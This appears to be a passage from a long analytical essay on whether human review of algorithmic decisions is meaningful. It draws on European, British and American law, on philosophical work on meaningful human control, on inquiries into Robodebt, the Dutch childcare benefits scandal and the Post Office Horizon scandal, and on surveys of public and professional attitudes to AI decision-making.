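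He adds that ineffective oversight does harm by reassuring the public about systems that agencies should perhaps not use at all, and by letting vendors and senior officials shift the blame to the people who review the decisions.

Green's reading of the evidence is a little too pessimistic. He cites the Allegheny study as an exception, and in the later Dane County trial, following the risk score alone would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge. Reviewers can do well under some conditions, but Green is still right to object to the assumption that they will.

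He instead proposes "institutional oversight", in two stages. Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task, and give evidence that any planned human oversight will work. It would then publish this explanation, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. The Polish scheme would have had trouble at the first stage, because the ministry had done no statistical work to connect the profiles with people's needs.

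One objection to Green's rule is that it could delay a tool that makes fewer mistakes than unaided officials, since agencies do not have to prove that those officials decide well. The rule also applies only to the choice of system. It might keep a bad program out of Owen's welfare office, but someone would still have to read Owen's letter once the office had approved a program.

### Legal tests of human involvement

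Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts solely automated decisions. European regulators say, in guidance that Green quotes, that an organisation must make sure human oversight is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" to fall outside the restriction. Courts have started to decide which arrangements meet that standard.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, and treated the removals as automated. Under the same reasoning, Tom's company would be in a weak position unless it could show that he had looked into the names on his list.

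In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered another way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender that then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This prevents the agency and the lender from each claiming that the other made the decision. Override rates may also be useful evidence, since a lender that almost never departs from a score will find it hard to deny drawing strongly on it.

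In February 2025, the same court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that such a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result. Sending them a complicated formula is not enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose.

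Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and welfare, to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match. These requirements are sensible, but they concern what reviewers are able to do, and the Polish clerks were also able to disregard their program. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that organisations should also keep testing whether their human control works, because untested oversight may fail to protect people and could leave them worse off.

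The European Commission has proposed changes to both European rules. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. It also proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

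Britain has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. The Act allows most fully automated decisions, defined as those with no "meaningful human involvement", as long as people can find out about them, comment, contest them and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so they would cover Owen's claim, which includes a doctor's note. For other claims, the Act relies mostly on review after the decision, which Green criticises because it leaves the effort to the person the decision harmed.

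California has a narrower, more specific rule. Since January 2025, health insurers there may use software to assess claims, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The software must also use the patient's own medical history, not just data about groups.

Requiring reviewers to belong to a certain profession does not ensure that they examine each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's description of its process. If the figure is right, a rule that only a doctor may refuse a claim would have changed very little, because doctors were already signing the refusals.

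### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to define more exactly what the law requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics pointed out that a person who presses a button when a light comes on has little control. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a general theory with two conditions.

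The first condition, tracking, requires a system to identify the human reasons that matter in the situation, weigh them and act on the result. The second, tracing, requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. "System" here means the whole arrangement, including the staff, their training and the rules they work under. The welfare office could therefore meet the tracking condition with quite simple software, if letters like Owen's reliably reached a caseworker who had time to read them.

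Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, uses a hiring case to show how tracing can fail. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant called April because an accredited program recommends it. He has good reason to trust the program, but it is biased against Black women and doesn't explain its recommendations. Herbert made the final decision but cannot say why April was rejected, so he did little more than pass on the program's recommendation. Appointing him as the responsible person is not enough to satisfy the tracing condition. He would also need training and a way to find out what a recommendation was based on.

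Kozlovski's main objection concerns cases where everybody understands the reasons but the reasons do not settle the matter. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they are not exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would decide the question, and for most people it would not. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. It differs from Dr Haas's uncertainty because there may be no single right answer, whereas Dr Haas thought that there was a right principle for allocating lungs but did not know which it was.

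This is a problem for tracking, because a system cannot follow the balance of reasons if that balance favours no option. Kozlovski considers proposals to limit which reasons a system tracks, or to rank them so that some always override others. Leaving out bad reasons does not help when the good ones do not settle the choice. A ranking would produce an answer, but somebody has to choose the ranking, and the reasons may not settle that choice either.

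Owen's claim could be such a case. Two careful caseworkers might agree on every fact and on the purpose of the savings limit, but still disagree about whether a funeral next week should count. A program would have to return one answer, and its designers may have chosen that answer without noticing, by how they ordered two rules or where they set a cut-off.

Kozlovski describes two ways of choosing when the available reasons don't settle the matter. One is to make a vague standard more precise, for instance by picking one acceptable definition of hardship. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that people can create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it, as someone might when deciding to become a musician. Chang's answer suits careers better than welfare claims, because Owen's payment should not depend on a caseworker's personal commitments. The office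 could make the commitment instead, by deciding openly how it will treat funeral money and applying that decision to later claimants too.

The objection also affects tracing, because a person asked to explain such a decision can say why it was acceptable but not why the alternative was wrong. The caseworker can still answer Owen honestly by telling him that his case could have gone either way and how the office chose. Besides catching the machine's errors, reviewers of claims like his can notice that a question is open and refer it to someone with the authority to settle it. An override rate does not measure how well they do that.

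## What inquiries into failed systems found

Academic researchers can study human review only where an organisation gives them access or leaves enough data behind. A public inquiry can demand emails and question officials under oath, and so find out who noticed that decisions were wrong and what happened when they objected. Inquiries in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain have examined systems that led public bodies to pursue many thousands of people for money they did not owe. None was a language model, and two did little more than arithmetic.

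### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to look for past overpayments. The scheme took the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office and spread them evenly over the reported period, which was often the whole financial year.

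Suppose Marta cooks at a ski resort. She earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when the resort is closed and she claims a benefit. She correctly reports no earnings for those fortnights, so she owes nothing. But the scheme would divide her $26,000 for the year by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight, and she would appear to have hidden $1,000 every time she claimed. If the benefit is $550 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 (invented figures), someone earning $1,000 should get only $125. The scheme would calculate that Marta had received $425 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in total, and could add a 10% penalty.

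Income averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay. It was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year does not match the tax year, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later inquiry.

The error would have mattered less if staff had still treated the result as a reason to look further. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the earlier practice in its overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

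Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and recipients had to disprove the debts. Some debts went back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to make people reply online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. The scheme averaged the earnings of those who did not reply, and of many who logged on and confirmed their yearly total without knowing how the department would use it. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

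The Royal Commission concluded that removing the human element from Robodebt "was a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But staff had begun to lose their discretion before the process was automated. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's figures if nobody replied. Early in 2016, months before the full online launch, a compliance officer called Colleen Taylor complained that staff could see evidence that no debt existed but had to ignore it. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her as writing that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act".

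### Warnings that changed nothing

Others had noticed the problem before Taylor. In November 2014 an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, called the proposal flawed because the law required a fortnightly assessment. The department's own lawyers raised the same concern. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 stated that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month claimed that no change was needed and that the new approach would not alter how officials assessed income. It did not mention averaging.

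Some recipients won appeals to a tribunal, which held that an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department then corrected that person's debt but kept averaging other recipients' earnings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level of appeal, so other recipients could not learn from them. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the averaging was unlawful, but officials never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had given similar advice.

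Models of organisational learning predict that an organisation will stop learning when its staff no longer handle unusual cases. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, compliance officers and tribunal members did handle such cases and drew the right conclusion, but the managers who could have changed the scheme had promised savings. The budget package that included it was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that people also trusted the system because they find uncertainty hard to tolerate. That may be true of some, but senior officials had been told in writing what was wrong.

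The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal with both problems. It recommended that departments publish the rules inside automated systems so that independent experts could examine them, and that a body have the power to audit such systems. It also recommended publishing significant tribunal decisions on social security and having senior managers spend some time serving the public.

### Who answered for Robodebt

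In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Officials knew exactly what the calculation did, so this was not the kind of responsibility gap that learning machines may create. Investigators have still disagreed about who was at fault.

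The Royal Commission criticised Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. He had read in February that the law would have to change and in March that it would not, and the commission found that he let Cabinet be misled because he did not ask why this had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) rejects this criticism. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, and for six to eight weeks ministers sat in budget meetings of four to six hours. They worked mainly from summaries and relied on departments to have checked the law. In effect, Cabinet was another human reviewer with full authority and very little time, like Tom with his list of 30 names. The anti-corruption investigators thought these conditions excused the minister, but the same conditions give reason to doubt Cabinet approval as a safeguard.

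The investigators found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and cleared it. The investigators did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because the evidence admissible in a criminal court was too weak. They cleared the other four of corruption, but stressed that serious maladministration differs from corruption and agreed that there had been a lot of it.

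The public service had already held its own inquiry. Information Age reports that it named two former department heads for breaches of the code of conduct and found 72 breaches by ten other officials. Neither former head could be punished, because both had left. In its *Executive summary*, the Australian Public Service Commission describes officials "lacking courage and curiosity to challenge assumptions". These are failures of judgement by the people who designed and defended the scheme, and who had taken over the discretion that compliance officers once held.

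The victims got money without having to wait for agreement about blame. A first settlement in 2021 paid about A$112 million on top of refunds. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. People who had repaid a false debt can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment that may bring them more. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements*, the Department of Social Services said it expected the first payments before the end of 2026.

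### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score claims for risk, and sent those with the highest scores to an official. The model was trained on earlier claims that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report by the human rights organisation Amnesty International, describes two serious faults in this system. The model gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Officials were also not told why a claim had scored highly, so a high score could make them suspicious without giving them anything specific to check.

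However, it was officials, not the model, who took allowances away, sometimes by stopping payments to every customer of a childminding agency they suspected of fraud. The worst harm came from a repayment rule known as "all or nothing". Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The allowance covers €10,000, and she has to pay the other €2,000 herself but can prove only €1,800 of it. Under the rule, officials demanded the whole €10,000 back. They could instead have reduced the allowance in proportion to the €11,800 she could account for, to about €9,833, which would have left her about €167 to repay.

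Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud and told to repay money between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Families lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care.

The Dutch parliament investigated twice. The first committee held several weeks of hearings and then published *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020). According to DutchNews.nl (2020), it found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had contributed to the injustice. The government resigned a month after the report was published. A second committee examined how the injustice could have happened and published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice") in 2024.

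The judges' part is the hardest to attribute to a machine. Parents could appeal to courts, where a judge with legal training had the whole file and no quota of claims to clear. But the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years although it knew the "disastrous consequences", according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). It had read the statute as leaving no choice, but in October 2019 it decided that the same statute allowed a proportionate reduction. The judges were the people best placed to use this discretion, but they had believed, or found it easier to believe, that they didn't have it.

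In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice.

The government later promised every victim at least €30,000 and checked claims only lightly so that it could pay quickly. At least 20,000 recipients were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), which cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC. If NRC is right, the state again gave up assessing individual cases carefully, this time in the parents' favour.

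### Horizon and the trusted computer

In Britain, the software itself was faulty. From 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran most of them had to make up any missing money, and Horizon sometimes showed losses that had never occurred. In one fault, the screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording a delivery of cash. Each further press of the "enter" key recorded the delivery again, so the branch seemed to have received several times the amount delivered. At a branch in the Scottish village of Dalmellington, this created a false shortfall of £24,000.

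English law made such errors hard to challenge in court. Prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament abolished this requirement in 1999, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not. That is reasonable for a simple device, such as a set of scales, whose faults are easy to see. But a sub-postmaster on trial for theft needed error logs and lists of known bugs to support her claim that the money had never been missing. Fujitsu and the Post Office held those records, and the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself.

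Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. They are perhaps the clearest case of people serving as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the failures of a system they had little control over. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned most of the convictions by statute. In January 2025 the government began a consultation on the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

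As of July 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first volume of its report, which covers the victims and their compensation. The inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes the victims' ordeal as "disastrous". At least 59 people had considered suicide, and the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, saw a real possibility that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened. According to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*, he was also satisfied that senior and some junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The rest of the report is to cover who knew what, and when. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* says the police are waiting for it before they recommend charges.

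Auditors, investigators, prosecutors, juries and judges still had to decide for themselves whether a sub-postmaster was a thief, and most of them trusted Horizon's accounts. An investigator might have wondered why so many people with no criminal record had apparently started stealing soon after Horizon was installed.

### A lawsuit over the end of care

No inquiry has examined the best-known private case, a program called nH Predict, so much less is certain about it. In the United States, many people over 65 get their public health insurance, Medicare, through a private company. The insurer may pay for time in a nursing home after a hospital stay. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need such care by comparing them with earlier patients.

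In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. They allege that the company used the program to refuse care and override doctors' decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) and Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth denies this and has said that the program only helps staff and families to plan, and that the company's decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

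The complaint also alleges that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. Even if that figure is right, it is not the error rate for all refusals, although many news stories have reported it as one. The complaint puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%, and patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the reversals are weak evidence about the refusals that were not appealed.

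In February 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about coverage, according to Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The patients say they paid for a human decision, so their claims do not depend on a general right to one.

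In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, which may show how often staff departed from the program's estimate. In August the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). By then, the court had not decided whether other patients could join the case as a class or whether the allegations were true.

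### Whether discretion would have helped

The three public scandals have different causes, and more human discretion would not have prevented all of them.

| | Fault in the software | Decisions by people | Would more discretion have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None in the averaging, which worked as designed | To treat an average as proof of a debt, and to carry on after legal warnings | Probably, if staff could check the facts before demanding money |
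| Dutch benefits | Higher risk scores for foreigners | To reclaim a whole allowance over a small shortfall | Only if officials and judges had been willing to use it |
| Horizon | False shortfalls | To prosecute without properly testing the accounts | Little, since investigators and courts already had it |

In Australia, staff had protected people partly by being slow. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 cases. Even careless officers could not have raised false debts on nearly the scale of Robodebt, and the tribunal or the newspapers would have had time to notice the errors.

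Defenders of automation can fairly reply that Marta needed accurate data. A program using her actual pay for each fortnight would have calculated no debt, and she would not have needed a sympathetic officer to rescue her. Likewise, a proportionate repayment rule would have spared most Dutch parents, whether a person or a computer applied it. Better rules would have prevented much of the harm in both countries, which supports Huq's case for better decisions rather than human ones.

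But somebody first has to notice that a rule is bad. Taylor and Palmen noticed because they saw what their employers' rules did to particular people, and they were prepared to say so. They were useful more for objecting to how their employers decided cases than for deciding cases themselves. A language model might also have flagged Marta's case if someone had asked it to look for implausible debts, but the managers who ignored their own lawyers probably would not have asked, or listened to the answer.

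Inquiries can explain how a system failed, but not how often such systems fail, because governments don't hold inquiries into systems that work. Computers decide millions of Dutch tax returns a year, and few people outside the Netherlands have heard about it. Relying on inquiries also skews the comparison with human decision-makers. Robodebt made the same mistake about hundreds of thousands of people, who could then bring a single lawsuit and attract national attention. If a thousand caseworkers each wrongly refuse forty people a year, all for different reasons, more people may suffer over a decade than in some of Centrelink's worst years, and there may never be an inquiry.

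## What surveys say people want and fear

Public inquiries hear mostly from people whom a system has already harmed. Surveys also reach people who have never thought about how their insurer or employer makes decisions, so their answers depend heavily on the information in the question. Still, a recurring finding is that people object to an algorithm much more when they see the decision as a moral one.

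### Moral trade-offs

In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) investigated why people object to algorithms making these trade-offs. They call a trade-off morally relevant if it could harm someone or limit their resources, freedoms or rights. They suspected that people expect an algorithm to maximise, that is, to choose whatever scores best on some measured outcome and ignore everything else.

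Researchers asked 707 people online how a health insurer's employee and its algorithm would each make a decision, such as whether to cover a prescribed drug. People thought the algorithm was more likely to maximise, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Another 706 people rated how likely they would be to leave the insurer if it started using an algorithm. The average was 1.81 out of 5 if the algorithm chose who received advertisements, but 3.38 if it decided on prescriptions.

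Dietvorst and Bartels told two more groups, of 201 and 405 people, that a person and an algorithm were equally accurate, so that a belief that algorithms make more mistakes could not explain their answers. Both groups considered six decisions, from who should get shop coupons to whom a helicopter should rescue from a flood, and answered on a scale from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm). In the smaller group, the average was 3.09 for the decision people thought involved morality most and 4.41, slightly towards the algorithm, for the one they thought involved it least. The larger group also rated how important each decision was, because people might want a human whenever a lot is at stake. Even after allowing for importance, people who thought a decision involved morality more had a stronger preference for the human.

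The last experiment varied the suspected cause directly. Its 1,605 participants read that the insurer needed a replacement for the employee who decided which drugs to cover. The replacement was either a new employee or an algorithm. Half of the participants also read that the company would train the replacement to maximise measurable outcomes. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to switch insurers:

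| Average from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch) | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| New employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| New algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Learning about the training changed people's views of the employee much more than their views of the algorithm, presumably because they already assumed that an algorithm would maximise. The gap between the two fell from 0.81 to 0.42, so the expectation of maximising seems to explain about half of the objection.

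The other half could have several causes. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people expect even a trained employee to consider other things. Hiring another employee is also a smaller change than bringing in an algorithm. Participants may also have assumed that an insurer would maximise its profits, in which case some were objecting to the goal rather than the method.

In *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*, McGuire and De Cremer (2022) report an experiment with slightly fewer than 176 participants. People found a moral decision less fair and legitimate, and were less willing to accept it, when the leader who made it was an algorithm rather than a human. Describing the human leader as humble made no significant difference, so McGuire and De Cremer conclude that people prefer human leaders mainly because they are human.

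Both studies predate the public release of ChatGPT. People who have since seen a language model discuss whether funeral money counts as savings may no longer think of an algorithm as a machine that maximises a single number.

### Hiring, dismissal and health care

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. About half thought AI should have no part in these decisions. More people would allow AI that only assists, with 34% accepting it for hiring and 26% for parole.

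YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,126 adult citizens. Of those with jobs, 61% would "definitely" not let AI decide whether they or a coworker is laid off, and 49% said the same about a raise or promotion. Only 31% definitely ruled out letting AI assign their daily tasks and set their schedule.

Yet when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults in March about a job where their "direct supervisor was an AI program" that did those same two things, 80% said they would be unwilling to take it. Part of the difference comes from the answer options, because YouGov's 31% leaves out people who would "probably" refuse. The word "supervisor" may also have put people off.

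Quinnipiac also asked people whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI had been proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Those who wanted both may have been seeking accuracy rather than rejecting the more accurate reader, since the question did not say how accurate the two would be together and most people would reasonably assume that a second reader helps. Few respondents would know that, in experiments, people working with AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

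These polls report no results on welfare benefits, so they do not show what the public would think of a machine deciding Owen's claim, but experiments on other decisions offer some guidance. *Fair governance with humans and machines* compared several ways of making public decisions, including in predictive policing. Participants rated fully automated decisions the least fair. They rated decisions that combined a machine's prediction with close human involvement the fairest, above decisions by people alone. In *Humans versus machines*, participants found a human working with an algorithm as acceptable as a human alone.

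### When people choose the machine

Some people prefer the machine when they have a real choice. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). A human recruiter interviewed some of them, an AI voice agent interviewed others, and a third group could choose. About 80% of that third group chose the AI, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The researchers suggest that applicants may have expected the AI to be fairer or more standardised, or may have liked being able to interview at any time.

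However, the AI only asked the questions. Human recruiters assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire, so these applicants were not choosing to have a machine decide. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants rejected by AI thought better of the organisation if a manager then reviewed the rejection.

Information about performance also makes a large difference to people's choices. The University of Arizona's *Algorithms are Making Many of Your Decisions* describes an experiment with four scenarios, including a bank loan and a traffic offence. Participants learned how accurate, fast and expensive the decision-maker was before choosing between a human and an algorithm, and 52.2% chose the algorithm. People who would refuse an unspecified AI in a poll might therefore accept a specific one with a good record.

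In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between pairs of decision-makers for bail or loans. Participants saw error rates for each one, such as the share of white and minority defendants wrongly held in jail. These rates strongly influenced their choices, but on average they still preferred a human to an algorithm with the same error rates.

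They cared much less about equal treatment. In the bail scenario, they valued closing a 20-point gap between the two groups' rates of wrongful detention about as much as lowering both rates by three points. The survey explained why such gaps matter, but people had to work out the size of the gaps themselves, which may have made the gaps easier to overlook.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers that varied a screening system's procedure and performance separately. Human involvement mattered more to them than any procedural feature, and the results suggest that applicants value procedure for more than correcting errors. This is some evidence that people want a human decision partly for its own sake, but it does not show that they are owed one.

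### What doctors and nurses fear

Professionals worry about their skills as well. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians fear losing their skills by relying too much on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report*, published in June 2026, for which Ipsos polled 152 nurses and 203 physicians in March. With samples this small, the difference between the two professions could be due to chance.

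The question was "How concerned are you about deskilling?", so some respondents may have been thinking of their profession rather than themselves. Most (73%) were at least somewhat sure they could tell, without looking it up, whether an AI's answer was clinically valid. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells reference software that doctors use to check such answers.

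Other surveys give very different figures. Diagnostic Imaging reports one in which 39% of respondents were concerned about losing clinical skills by relying too much on AI. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* summarises another, in which 88% of doctors were at least mildly apprehensive about skill loss and 70% were concerned about the students and residents now in training. Doctors clearly take the possibility seriously, but surveys of their fears can't measure how much skill anyone has lost, which has been hard to measure even in the studies of endoscopists.

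Doctors who use AI may also lose the respect of their colleagues. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, showed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins one of three descriptions of a doctor choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The clinicians then rated the doctor's skill and competence from 1 to 7:

| How the doctor decided | Clinical skill | Overall competence |
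|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| Used AI to verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| Used AI as the main decision-making tool | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The lowest ratings may be fair, since a doctor who lets AI do most of the work has shown little skill. It is harder to justify marking down a doctor who made the decision and then checked it with AI. The same clinicians rated AI as useful for making assessments accurate, so they penalised a colleague for using something they thought would help.

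A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to hide that they use AI, or to skip a worthwhile check. But the penalty may also encourage doctors to keep practising without AI. All the clinicians worked for one hospital system and answered in August and September 2024, when AI was less common in medicine. In the Wolters Kluwer surveys, the share of doctors who never used AI at work fell from 43% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, so the penalty may have shrunk.

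Patients may react similarly. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found that 1,276 adults rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, even when they used it only for administration, though the differences were small.

### What managers report

In the OECD survey of managers published in February 2025, 90% of American firms had software for managing staff, compared with 76% to 81% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The differences were larger for tools that evaluate workers, which about 90% of American firms had, but only 35% of the European firms and 11% of the Japanese ones.

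Among managers whose firms used these tools, 60% said the software had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more information and autonomy. The survey includes simple scheduling tools, which may free a manager's time without deciding anything important. This could explain the reported gain in autonomy, which would be surprising if algorithms take discretion away from managers.

Nearly two-thirds of these managers had noticed at least one problem. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), and 27% could not follow the software's logic. Managers who cannot follow a recommendation will struggle to judge whether it improved the decision, so the 60% may be too high. Nearly nine in ten managers said their firm had some safeguard, most often written guidelines, but even with guidelines it is evidently not always clear who is accountable for a mistake.

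### What preferences prove

If people reject a machine because they wrongly believe it makes more mistakes, an office might serve them better by correcting the belief than by acting on it. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, people's beliefs about accuracy partly explained how fair they thought each procedure was. The Living Library's *Do people like algorithms?* describes surveys in which a short description of an algorithm's data moved many people towards choosing it. But at least a third of people clearly preferred either a human or an algorithm, and such information did not change their preference.

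Preferences may also change as people become familiar with AI. Cary Coglianese implies this in The Regulatory Review when he predicts that people may one day demand machine decisions. YouGov's figures seem to support the idea, since 59% of workers who use AI daily would let it evaluate their performance, compared with 8% of those who never use it. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it.

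Changes over time are a better test, and so far they do not support the prediction. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. Over the same period, confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%, while the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that fewer people than in 2023 think AI is worse than humans at driving or giving medical advice, but that opinions of its hiring recommendations have hardly changed. But two or three years is a short time, and most people's experience of AI is with chatbots they chose to use, not systems that make decisions about them.

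A majority's preference also does not determine what an organisation owes an individual. Bridget, for example, might be among the 3% who would trust the AI alone. Hospitals could let patients choose, at least where the choice does not affect anyone else's treatment. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don't think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026) found in June that many people would like more say over AI in their health care.

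Even mistaken preferences matter, because people are less willing to accept a decision they see as illegitimate. Dietvorst therefore advises organisations to consider giving a human the final say on clearly moral decisions, which makes the result feel more acceptable, according to Chicago Booth. But the result could also feel more acceptable with a reviewer like Tom, who had four minutes for each name. People who tell a pollster they want a human involved probably imagine someone who reads the file. A survey could test this by telling them how long the reviewer has.
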